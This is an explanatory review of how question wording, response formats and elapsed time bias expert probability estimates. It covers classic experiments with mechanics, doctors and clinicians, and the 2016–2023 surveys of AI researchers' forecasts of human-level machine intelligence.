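# How question wording and timing affect expert estimates of technology risk

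## How experts are asked for a probability

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from people with relevant knowledge. It is used by food regulators, engineers who study reactor accidents, and health economists who must judge a treatment before the evidence is complete. Researchers have also used it to ask how soon AI systems will outperform people and how much harm those systems could do. The public usually sees the result as a number and a deadline, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. That number depends on what the experts know, how the question was worded, and when they answered it.

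Analysts usually estimate a risk by counting past events, as insurers do with house fires, but rare disasters provide too few events to count. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (2024), a paper on ice sheets and sea-level rise, groups nuclear accidents with earthquakes and volcanic eruptions because they are infrequent and very damaging, and analysts lack both data and tested models for them. Risk analysts have relied on expert judgement in such cases for more than 50 years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts because data on many AI risks are thin and the technology changes fast. Even existing records of past accidents may describe systems that are no longer in use.

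In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan defends elicitation for decisions that cannot wait until the science is done. It is still not an inexpensive substitute for research. He also warns that people can know a great deal about a subject and still be unable to predict it, and he is more doubtful the more the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. The harm a new technology does depends a good deal on such behavior.

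### What the number means

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something is true or will happen, given all their evidence. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces the idea back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926. Roughly, an expert who gives an event a 10% chance should think 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens.

An expert's probability is a personal belief, but it must still follow the laws of probability. The chance that something happens by 2035 cannot be smaller than the chance that it happens by 2030, since the longer period includes the shorter one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and 196 of them broke this rule by giving lower probabilities for later dates. The team treated those answers as errors and removed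 them.

Words such as "likely" cannot replace numerical probabilities, because experts interpret them differently. Morgan describes an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to such words. The lowest probability that an adviser would call "likely" differed between advisers by a factor of about 10,000.

A point estimate is a single number given without the range or distribution around it. A distribution spreads a person's belief over all the values that a quantity might take. Morgan shows how to build one with a colleague who has often driven to the airport. He asks for the longest the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague recalls a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight, and he raises the maximum to 65. He puts the minimum between 25 and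 30. He then gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes more than 40. So 35% of his belief lies below 40 minutes, 63% between 40 and 60, and 2% above 60. Morgan asks for the best single guess last to avoid anchoring, in which a number mentioned early pulls later answers towards it.

If he had stopped at the first reply, he would have recorded a maximum of 45 minutes for a drive that the colleague, once pressed, thought would probably take more than 40. Even so, according to *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, most of the literature on using expert opinion in that field covers methods for getting single values with no uncertainty attached.

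For an event that may happen once, the uncertain quantity is its date. The distribution is a curve that rises over the years, and "10% by 2030" is one point on it. Two experts can agree on that point but disagree about the rest of the curve, as when one spreads the probability evenly over the years and the other puts most of it just before 2030. This difference matters once time has passed since the estimate was made.

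### Two questions about one event

A survey can estimate such a curve from either axis. One example of an event is high-level machine intelligence, which surveys of AI researchers define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

- A fixed-years question names the year and asks for the probability. How likely is it that such machines will be feasible within 10 years? Within 20? Within 40?
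- A fixed-probabilities question names the probability and asks for the year. In how many years will there be a 10% chance that such machines are feasible? A 50% chance? A 90% chance?

Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years (the fixed-years form) and "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50% (the fixed-probabilities form). In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the two forms logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on the probability curve. But the fixed-years form produced later dates in their survey and in later surveys in the series. The researchers do not know which form is more accurate, so they average the two.

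Equivalent questions should get equal answers. Tversky and Kahneman call this principle invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), and state it for choices, saying that different descriptions of the same problem should lead to the same preference. Psychologists coined the term "framing effects" for violations of invariance, using examples about gains and losses, and the term still has this meaning in its narrow sense. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, reproduces the best-known example, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them took the certain option, although it was the same as the first group's.

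Survey researchers use the term "framing effect" more broadly. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects*, include the effects of question wording and the order of answer choices. Forecasting surveys need this broader sense because they seldom ask anyone to choose between a gain and a loss. It covers any change in an answer caused by wording, order, format or scale when the thing asked about stays the same, such as the difference between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

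Many changes in wording fail the condition that the thing asked about stays the same. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) separates equivalent descriptions from those that emphasise different sides of an issue, as when a politician presents aid to the poor either as a humanitarian act or as a cost to the state. People can respond differently to such differences in emphasis without being inconsistent. Similarly, "human extinction" and "human extinction or permanent disempowerment" are different events, and experts should give the second a probability at least as high as the first.

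McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that even logically equivalent wordings may deserve different answers. An 85% survival rate and a 15% mortality rate are logically equivalent, but speakers do not choose between them at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice. Similarly, a survey respondent asked about the next 10, 20 and 40 years might infer that the survey's designers think those are the years that matter. McKenzie and colleagues also argue that people's values are often too coarse to rank every pair of options, in which case a choice that changes with the wording is not an error. Something similar seems plausible for beliefs. An expert whose real view is "somewhere between 5% and 15%" might say 6% under one wording and 12% under another without being irrational, but a policymaker who sees only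 the 6% may mistake it for a measurement.

### How an estimate ages

Timing can also make an estimate go wrong, even when the wording stays the same. A snapshot estimate is one that researchers collect once, at a known date, and do not revise. The relevant date is the elicitation date, when the experts answered, which is often months before publication. Saeri and colleagues polled experts in late 2025 about the five years to late 2030. The study came out in June 2026, when roughly half a year of that period had passed.

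An estimate can become outdated because its time window shrinks. Suppose the risk of some event over five years is 10%, which Saeri and colleagues use as a reference level for comparing risks, and the rate is constant. The chance of getting through all five years without the event is 0.9, so the chance of getting through any one year is the fifth root of 0.9, or about 0.979. That leaves a risk of about 2.1% a year. If the first year passes without the event, the risk over the other four is 1 − 0.979⁴, or about 8.1%. Anyone who still quotes 10% for the original deadline is overstating the risk a little, and the overstatement grows with each year that passes without the event.

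The rate might instead double each year if a technology is spreading or improving quickly. If the five-year total is still 10%, the first-year risk is then only about 0.3%, and most of the risk falls near the end of the period.

| Years passed without the event | Risk left before the deadline, constant rate | Risk left before the deadline, rate doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
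| 1 | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 5.3% |

If the rate of risk doubles every year, an estimate of 10% within five years stays nearly right for the original deadline for a couple of years, but it becomes badly wrong if the deadline is moved. After a year without the event, the risk over the *next* five years is 19%, compared with 10% if the rate is constant. A researcher who repeats the question every year with the words "within five years" could therefore see the answer almost double even though no expert had changed their mind. Readers cannot tell from a point estimate of 10% whether the experts had a constant or a doubling rate in mind.

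New evidence can also make an estimate outdated. A year without the event is itself evidence, though it is weak for rare events. Suppose an expert thinks the true five-year risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, at a constant rate, for an average of 10%. A year without the event makes the lower figure slightly more credible, so the risk for the remaining four years is 8.0%, instead of the 8.1% it would be if the five-year risk were known to be 10%. News about the technology can change opinion much more. In the 2022 survey, AI researchers as a group gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. When Grace and colleagues asked again in October 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. The passage of time alone cannot explain this shift, because a year without the event should, if anything, push the expected date later.

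Finally, a question can stop producing forecasts because the event it asks about has already happened. To keep their surveys comparable, Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about every task on their 2016 list, whether or not AI could already do it. For a task AI can already do, an answer to "how soon?" shows at best whether respondents have noticed, or how strictly they read the task description. Respondents to the same survey estimated that AI would solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or around 2050. Once AI solves such a problem, that question will no longer produce forecasts either.

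A question can also go out of date because of the test it uses. Suppose a question defines a dangerous system by its score on a standard test, and the leading systems all come to score near the maximum. The test is then saturated, and the score no longer separates the more dangerous systems from the less dangerous ones. Researchers can correct for a shorter time window with arithmetic and account for new evidence by collecting new answers, but if the test is saturated, they have to write a new question.

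### Disagreement and calibration

Experts who read identical wording on the same day still differ, often widely. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Morgan would rather show ordinary disagreement like this than average it away, since a combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. But some disagreement comes from the question, and Saeri and colleagues call it artificial when it arises because people misunderstood a definition. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) therefore requires a well-defined question before anyone gives a probability.

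Researchers assign question wordings to experts at random to separate framing effects from disagreement among the experts. Each group then has the same mix of optimists and pessimists, apart from chance differences, so a large gap between the group averages has to come from the wording. To test whether estimates have gone out of date, researchers ask similar people the same question, worded the same way, at two dates.

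Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% probability, about one in ten of them happens. O'Hagan cites studies of people in general in which participants gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the true value, but as few as 65% of the ranges did. He is cautious about these results, partly because researchers may pick quiz questions with surprising answers. He also suspects that people take "95%" to mean only "very likely". In a small exercise on one of his courses, participants imagined a taxi ride to Heathrow and gave an upper limit for how long it would take. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he had asked for a limit they were 95% confident of or one they were "almost sure" of.

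Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and hardly any exist for catastrophes. A single early event is weak evidence against a forecast of even odds by 2050, because that forecast allows for the event happening early. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Framing experiments can partly check estimates without known outcomes. If two equivalent wordings produce estimates of 5% and 15% for the same event, at least one estimate is off by five points or more. If the estimates agree, both could still be wrong by the same amount.

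## Experiments with mechanics, doctors and clinicians

Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the 1970s, mostly on familiar subjects such as cars, illnesses and hospital patients. One of the earliest was about fault trees, diagrams that start with a failure and branch into possible causes, then into more specific ones. Engineers use them to work out how a system might fail, and rely on them when a technology is too new to have a record of accidents, as nuclear power was then. Somebody has to decide which branches to draw, and *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) tested whether people notice when some are missing.

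### Why a car will not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that used a tree diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. A second group saw a shorter tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The instructions for both groups included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

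Removing causes from the diagram does not change how often they make cars break down, so the students with the short tree should have moved the three missing causes into "all other problems", which would have held 47% of the failures. They gave it 14% and spread most of the difference across the causes still listed. The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

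| Cause | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, short tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, short tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Everything else | 47% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

In the full-tree columns, "everything else" is the sum of "all other problems" and the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Another 26 students saw the opposite half of the tree, without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They should have put 61% under "all other problems", but they put 23%.

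Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but the mechanics' results were a little better than that suggests. With the short tree, their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen from 6% to 44%. It rose about 41% of the way, compared with only 16% for the students on the same tree. The mechanics still left out more than half of what they should have added. The size of their advantage over the students is very uncertain, because the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics.

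A follow-up study found the same thing, and people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This second finding matters more for risk estimates than the change in how people divided the probability among causes. If a panel works from an incomplete list of ways a technology could cause harm, its estimate of the total harm may be too low, even if the form has an "other" box.

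Fischhoff and colleagues found only small effects from adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches. But when they split one branch into two, people gave the two parts together more weight than the original branch.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) give three possible reasons for the missing probability. People may not think of causes that the diagram leaves out (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, since a corroded battery terminal could count as a battery fault or as something else (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the causes that matter (credibility). Only the availability explanation involves a failure of memory. Trusting the diagram is reasonable if its author knows about cars. McKenzie and colleagues similarly argue that a listener can learn from a speaker's choice of words.

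### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, gave a general account of such results. Standard probability theory assigns a probability to an event, regardless of how people describe it. In support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. The theory describes how people judge probabilities without recommending that they judge this way.

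Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the formula. Someone compares a description A with an alternative B, knowing that exactly one of them is true. The evidence for A gives it some amount of support, s(A), and the evidence for B gives it s(B). The judged probability of A is its share of the total:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has three times as much support as B, the person judges A 75% likely. Support can come from data, such as a murder rate, or from a loose impression, such as how much a student resembles a typical engineer.

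Everything so far agrees with ordinary probability. The departure comes from how support adds up when a broad description covers several narrower ones. Koehler and colleagues use the example of homicide, which either an acquaintance or a stranger must have committed:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

Unpacking a description means spelling out its parts. People tend to judge an event more probable when its description is unpacked, and less probable when the alternative is unpacked. The list of parts may remind them of possibilities they had overlooked, or draw more attention to ones they already had in mind.

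Suppose four outcomes are possible and the evidence for each is equally good, so each has a support of 1 and a correct probability of 25%. Someone asked only about the first outcome compares it with "not the first", which should have a support of 3. If the person gives the three unnamed outcomes only half their proper weight, that support falls to 1.5, and the answer is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40%. The same happens for each of the other three outcomes, so the four answers add up to 160%. With only two outcomes, "not the first" refers to a single outcome, and the theory predicts that the two answers add up to 100%.

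Koehler and colleagues tested this on 115 students and staff at Stanford University. Participants read that a student was majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology and had taken a certain course. They then judged the probability of each major separately. The four answers should have added up to 100%, but 108 of the 115 participants gave answers that totaled more. Totals were higher when the course suited all four majors, as statistics does, than when it suited none of them especially well, as with French literature. Evidence that fits every possibility equally should not change the total. Koehler and colleagues suggest that when the possibility being judged seems well supported, people think less about the alternatives.

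A survey about a new technology could have the same problem. If alarming news makes every kind of harm look more plausible, and the survey asks about each kind separately, the answers could rise by more than the news justifies.

### Diagnoses missing from the list

Doctors estimate probabilities as part of their work, and they often find out later whether they were right. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half, chosen at random, divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list gave the three added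 diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%. The estimated probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

Forgetting cannot explain the result of another of their experiments. The team described a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University, and asked each of them about one outcome. The average answers were:

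- 14% that he would die in hospital
- 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year
- 55% that he would live between one and ten years
- 69% that he would live more than ten years

These outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, yet the answers add up to 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. Doctors already know that a patient might live for five years, but Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that naming an interval draws attention to it. All four averages were also higher than the rates in the medical literature.

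The researchers accept that the doctors may have taken the question as a hint that the outcome was likely, but they give several reasons why this cannot fully explain the effect. If being asked about an outcome made it seem more likely, estimates for both "survive" and "die" should be too high. The researchers gave 149 medical students the same heart attack case and asked half about survival and half about death. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost exactly 100%. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew that colleagues were assessing other outcomes. The effect has also appeared outside medicine, even when people knew that their question had been chosen at random.

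The wording also changed what people recommended. Another 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids. 20% recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32% when it also listed more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

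Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities described in equal detail. This is sensible, but a longer list does not always make an estimate more accurate. Someone who wants a high figure for a disaster can list twenty ways it might happen and describe the alternative only as "no disaster". Psychologists have also found that naming atypical examples can lower people's estimates of the probability of the whole category.

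### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed a simpler mechanism in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suggested that people start with an "ignorance prior", which gives each of K categories a probability of 1/K, and then adjust too little for what they know. This would produce partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly over whatever categories a question offers.

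Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance that a technology will cause severe harm. One form offers three categories: no harm, moderate harm and severe harm. An equal split would give severe harm 33%. If the expert moves 80% of the way from there to her real belief, she answers about 15%. Another form divides severe harm into three types, so it takes up three of five categories and an equal split gives it 60%. With the same adjustment, she now answers 20% for severe harm overall, even though her belief hasn't changed.

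Equal shares predict the Stanford doctors' estimates fairly well. "None of the above" was one of three categories on the short list, so its equal share was 33%. The matching possibilities took up four of the six categories on the long list, or 67%. The doctors' averages were 50% and 69%. Support theory also predicts an increase, so this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Fox and Clemen report that forgotten causes, ambiguous categories and hints from the researcher could not fully explain partition dependence in their own studies.

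They found the effect both for separate events and for continuous quantities whose range the form divides into intervals. A question about when a technology will arrive also has to divide time into intervals. Someone drawn towards an equal split would give different estimates if offered "before 2030", "2030 to 2035" and "after 2035" than if offered five periods before 2035. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose profession includes drawing up such questions, were still susceptible to it.

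Asking for a range instead of a point estimate does not solve the problem. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. They could have expressed ignorance with a wide range, but their answers still depended on the number of categories.

### Scales, percentages and frequencies

The response scale can affect an estimate even when the question describes only one event. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to read summaries of real patients in psychiatric hospitals and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. Clinicians whose scale had finer steps among the small probabilities gave lower probabilities than those whose scale had fewer steps there. The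 difference remained when clinicians judged frequencies instead of probabilities, and when the researchers first taught them how to make such judgements.

Clinicians gave lower estimates of violence risk on average when they answered in frequencies rather than percentages, but a patient they had rated at "10 out of 100" seemed more dangerous to them than one they had rated at "10%". Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found a similar gap when someone else supplied the number, with "2 out of 10" producing a much higher perceived risk than "20%". They think this is because a frequency makes people picture the violent patients. In a follow-up paper, *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". So changing a report from percentages to frequencies could make its readers more worried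 even if the experts' estimates had fallen.

These clinical studies could not compare the answers with a true probability for each patient. Death rates make that comparison possible. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor, who asked four groups of people how deadly various conditions were. The questions were mathematically interchangeable:

- For every 100,000 people who have the condition, how many die?
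- A stated number of people had the condition. How many died?
- For each person who died, how many had the condition but survived?
- A stated number of people died. How many had the condition but survived?

The researchers converted all the answers into deaths per 100,000 people with the condition.

| Condition | Actual rate | Deaths per 100,000 | Deaths among a stated number of patients | Survivors for each death | Survivors for a stated number of deaths |
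|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 37,500 | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 |
| Heart attacks | 16,250 | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 |
| Diabetes | 800 | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 |
| Asthma | 33 | 155 | 12 | 14 | 599 |
| Influenza | 1 | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 |

For heart attacks, the highest estimate was about 210 times the lowest. People asked for the number of survivors per death gave answers equivalent, on average, to about 760, when the true figure was about five. No single format was best for every condition. The rankings varied much less between formats than the numbers did. Strokes, heart attacks and cancer ranked among the four deadliest of the 13 conditions in the full experiment, whichever format was used. A survey that uses one format throughout may therefore be a better guide to which risks are larger than to how large any of them is.

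Estimates of rare events may be especially sensitive to format, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament tested this by asking some people for the probability of human extinction as a percentage and others for odds of "1 in X".

### Earlier numbers and earlier questions

A number can influence an answer even when it obviously has nothing to do with the question. In the classic experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked participants what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

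Experts can also be anchored by their own first guess. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set limits that should contain the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of true values fall outside them. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people start from a best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction. In many protocols, questions about the extremes therefore come before the question about the middle value, as they did in Morgan's exercise about the drive to the airport.

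Narrow ranges do not prove anchoring, because people who fail to remember unusual cases would also set limits that are too narrow. Morgan's colleague did this until a follow-up question helped him remember.

In an online survey, there is usually nobody to ask the follow-up question. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) studied surveys that experts fill in online or in a workbook. They model each answer as a weighted average of the expert's real belief, an equal split over the categories, and two anchors from the expert's answers to earlier questions. They call the pull of the earlier answers carryover bias.

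Suppose an expert's real belief is 5%, an equal split would give 20%, and the two earlier answers serving as anchors are 30% and 40%. If the real belief has a weight of 70% and each of the other three has 10%, the expert will answer 3.5 + 2 + 3 + 4, or 12.5%. That is more than double the expert's real belief, although the expert has learned nothing new about the risk. Low earlier answers would raise the estimate much less, so the same question could get different answers depending on where it appears in the questionnaire. Randomizing the order for each expert would prevent a single sequence from influencing everyone's answers, but each answer would still be somewhat biased.

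Prava and colleagues propose using such a model to estimate the biases and correct for them. This requires enough answers to separate the weights from the beliefs, and a survey that asks each expert one question about one catastrophe does not provide enough.

### How far expertise protects

Knowing the subject seems to help somewhat. The mechanics corrected more for the missing branches than the students did, and partition dependence weakened with knowledge in Fox and Clemen's studies. This would be expected if people rely on the categories in the question when they know little about the subject. A mechanic who has replaced hundreds of batteries can start from that experience, which is a better guide than an equal split across the categories.

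But subject knowledge does not remove the effects. The doctors' probabilities added up to far more than 100%, and Koehler and colleagues mention that options traders, who price uncertain events for a living, show the same pattern. Experts can also be overconfident about a quantity in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a test that asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each engineer gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. Because all seven were predicting the same embankment, this is closer to one failure than to seven independent ones.

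Training in probability has had limited success in reducing overconfidence. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. The researchers then gave 40 other people a 20-minute lecture on odds and calibration before the same task. The share of answers with odds of at least 50 to 1 fell from more than half to about a third. Answers at those odds were correct 83% of the time, but should have been correct at least 98% of the time.

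Warnings helped even less. People overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from quiet ones, such as diabetes. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) told people to avoid the sources of this bias, but people could not correct for them. The response-scale effect also persisted among forensic clinicians after they were given instructions. A paragraph about bias at the top of a survey probably would not do better.

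All of this evidence comes from judgements about things that happen often. Cars fail to start every day, so people can count the causes. When a technology has never caused a catastrophe, nobody knows all the ways it could cause one. Researchers can show that a longer list of causes raises the estimate, but they cannot say which list gives the right answer because they have no complete list for comparison. Experts on such a technology also don't get the feedback that a mechanic gets. If that feedback protects mechanics from the effect of list length, specialists in AI or synthetic biology may have less protection when they forecast disasters than when they forecast next year's products.

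Most of the answers in these experiments also lay between about 5% and 80%, while many estimates of catastrophe are far smaller. Even a modest bias can greatly distort estimates that small. Suppose a yes-or-no question moves every answer one-tenth of the way towards 50%. Someone who believes 40% would say 41%, a barely noticeable change, but someone who believes 1% would say 5.9%, almost six times their real belief. The laboratory studies do not establish whether the answers of experts on rare risks shift by that much. Finding out would require varying the wording within surveys about those risks.

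## The surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The survey asks some questions in more than one wording, so readers can compare two wordings within one edition. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that almost all the questions in that edition repeat earlier ones, so readers can also compare answers to the same wording across several dates.

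### From answers to a date

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey open | May to June | June to August | October |
| People contacted | Authors at two leading machine learning conferences | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | Authors at six leading conferences and journals |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

The invitations included little information about the subject, so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to take part. Grace and colleagues also compared 369 people who answered in 2023 with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not, but most such differences had no clear link to people's forecasts. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Enthusiasts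 and worriers therefore probably did not dominate the sample, but most respondents were answering a question they had not thought about much. In laboratory studies, wording had more influence on people who knew less.

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, got fixed-years questions throughout the survey, and the other half got fixed-probabilities questions.

Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve. Suppose someone says that machines have a 10% chance of being able to do every task within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. The researchers fit a gamma curve to these points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with one number controlling its shape and another controlling how far it stretches. They choose the two numbers that bring the curve as close as possible to the three points. Then, for each future year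 t, they average the curves of all N respondents:

P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The headline date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%. Averaging respondents' 50% years would not work, because some people answer "never". In 2023 the team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so one such answer among 1,000 would add 100,000 years to the average.

### Twice as far away

In 2023, respondents who got fixed-years questions gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 34 years, while those who got fixed-probabilities questions gave the same chance within 17 years. The combined estimate was 24 years, or 2047. A survey that used only one form would have reported roughly 2057 or 2040. Each group had more than 800 people, so chance differences between the groups can't explain a gap this large.

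The fitted curves did not create the gap, because it also appears in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the medians for the task question and for a similar question about occupations:

| What respondents estimated | Median, every task | Median, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
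| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, the typical fixed-probabilities respondent reached 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20. The typical fixed-years respondent took 10 years and 40 years to reach the same levels. (The task question stops at 40 years because of a mistake in an earlier edition. The researchers kept the mistake so that the editions would stay comparable.)

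Forecasts for individual jobs differ in the same way. The typical fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. About 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

Nobody has established why the fixed-years form produces later dates. Part of the reason could be that some respondents doubt the event will ever happen. On a fixed-years question, they can express that doubt by giving no probability above, say, 60%. The fixed-probabilities wording implies that the chance will eventually reach 90%, and respondents who disagree have to think of typing "never". This would mostly distort the upper end of the curve, though, and the twofold gap already appears at 10%. Anchoring on the numbers in the question could also contribute, since one group sees 10, 20 and 40 years while the other sees 10%, 50% and 90%.

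In the 2016 survey, the form of the question affected answers less than where the respondent had studied. Grace and colleagues used a regression to separate the influences on when each person gave the milestone in the task question a 50% chance of having been reached. With other factors held constant, people asked the fixed-probabilities version expected the milestone about 30% sooner than people asked the fixed-years version. The expected time until the milestone differed by a factor of almost three between people who had studied in North America and people who had studied in Asia.

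### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor" instead of high-level machine intelligence. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation arrives when this is true of every occupation. Respondents to both questions were told to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

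| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job too. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. In the 2023 survey, respondents put it 69 years later, and the gap was larger in the two earlier editions. Grace and colleagues say this is a framing effect insofar as the two questions refer to the same event, and that they do not know what causes it.

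One possible explanation for the gap is that only the task question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without that assumption, anyone who fears a major war or an economic collapse should give later dates. But by 2051 the average curve for tasks has passed 50%, while the one for occupations has reached only 20%. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, respondents to the occupation question would need to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption that prevents full automation by 2051. Few people are likely to be that pessimistic.

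The occupation question also came at the end of a series. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and gave a date for that too. Someone who has just put one job at 2100 cannot sensibly say that machines will be able to do all jobs by 2050. The task question had no such prompt, so respondents could overlook the hardest tasks, much as the mechanics overlooked causes missing from their diagram. The occupations respondents named as among the last fell most often into the "computer and mathematical" category, which includes their own work.

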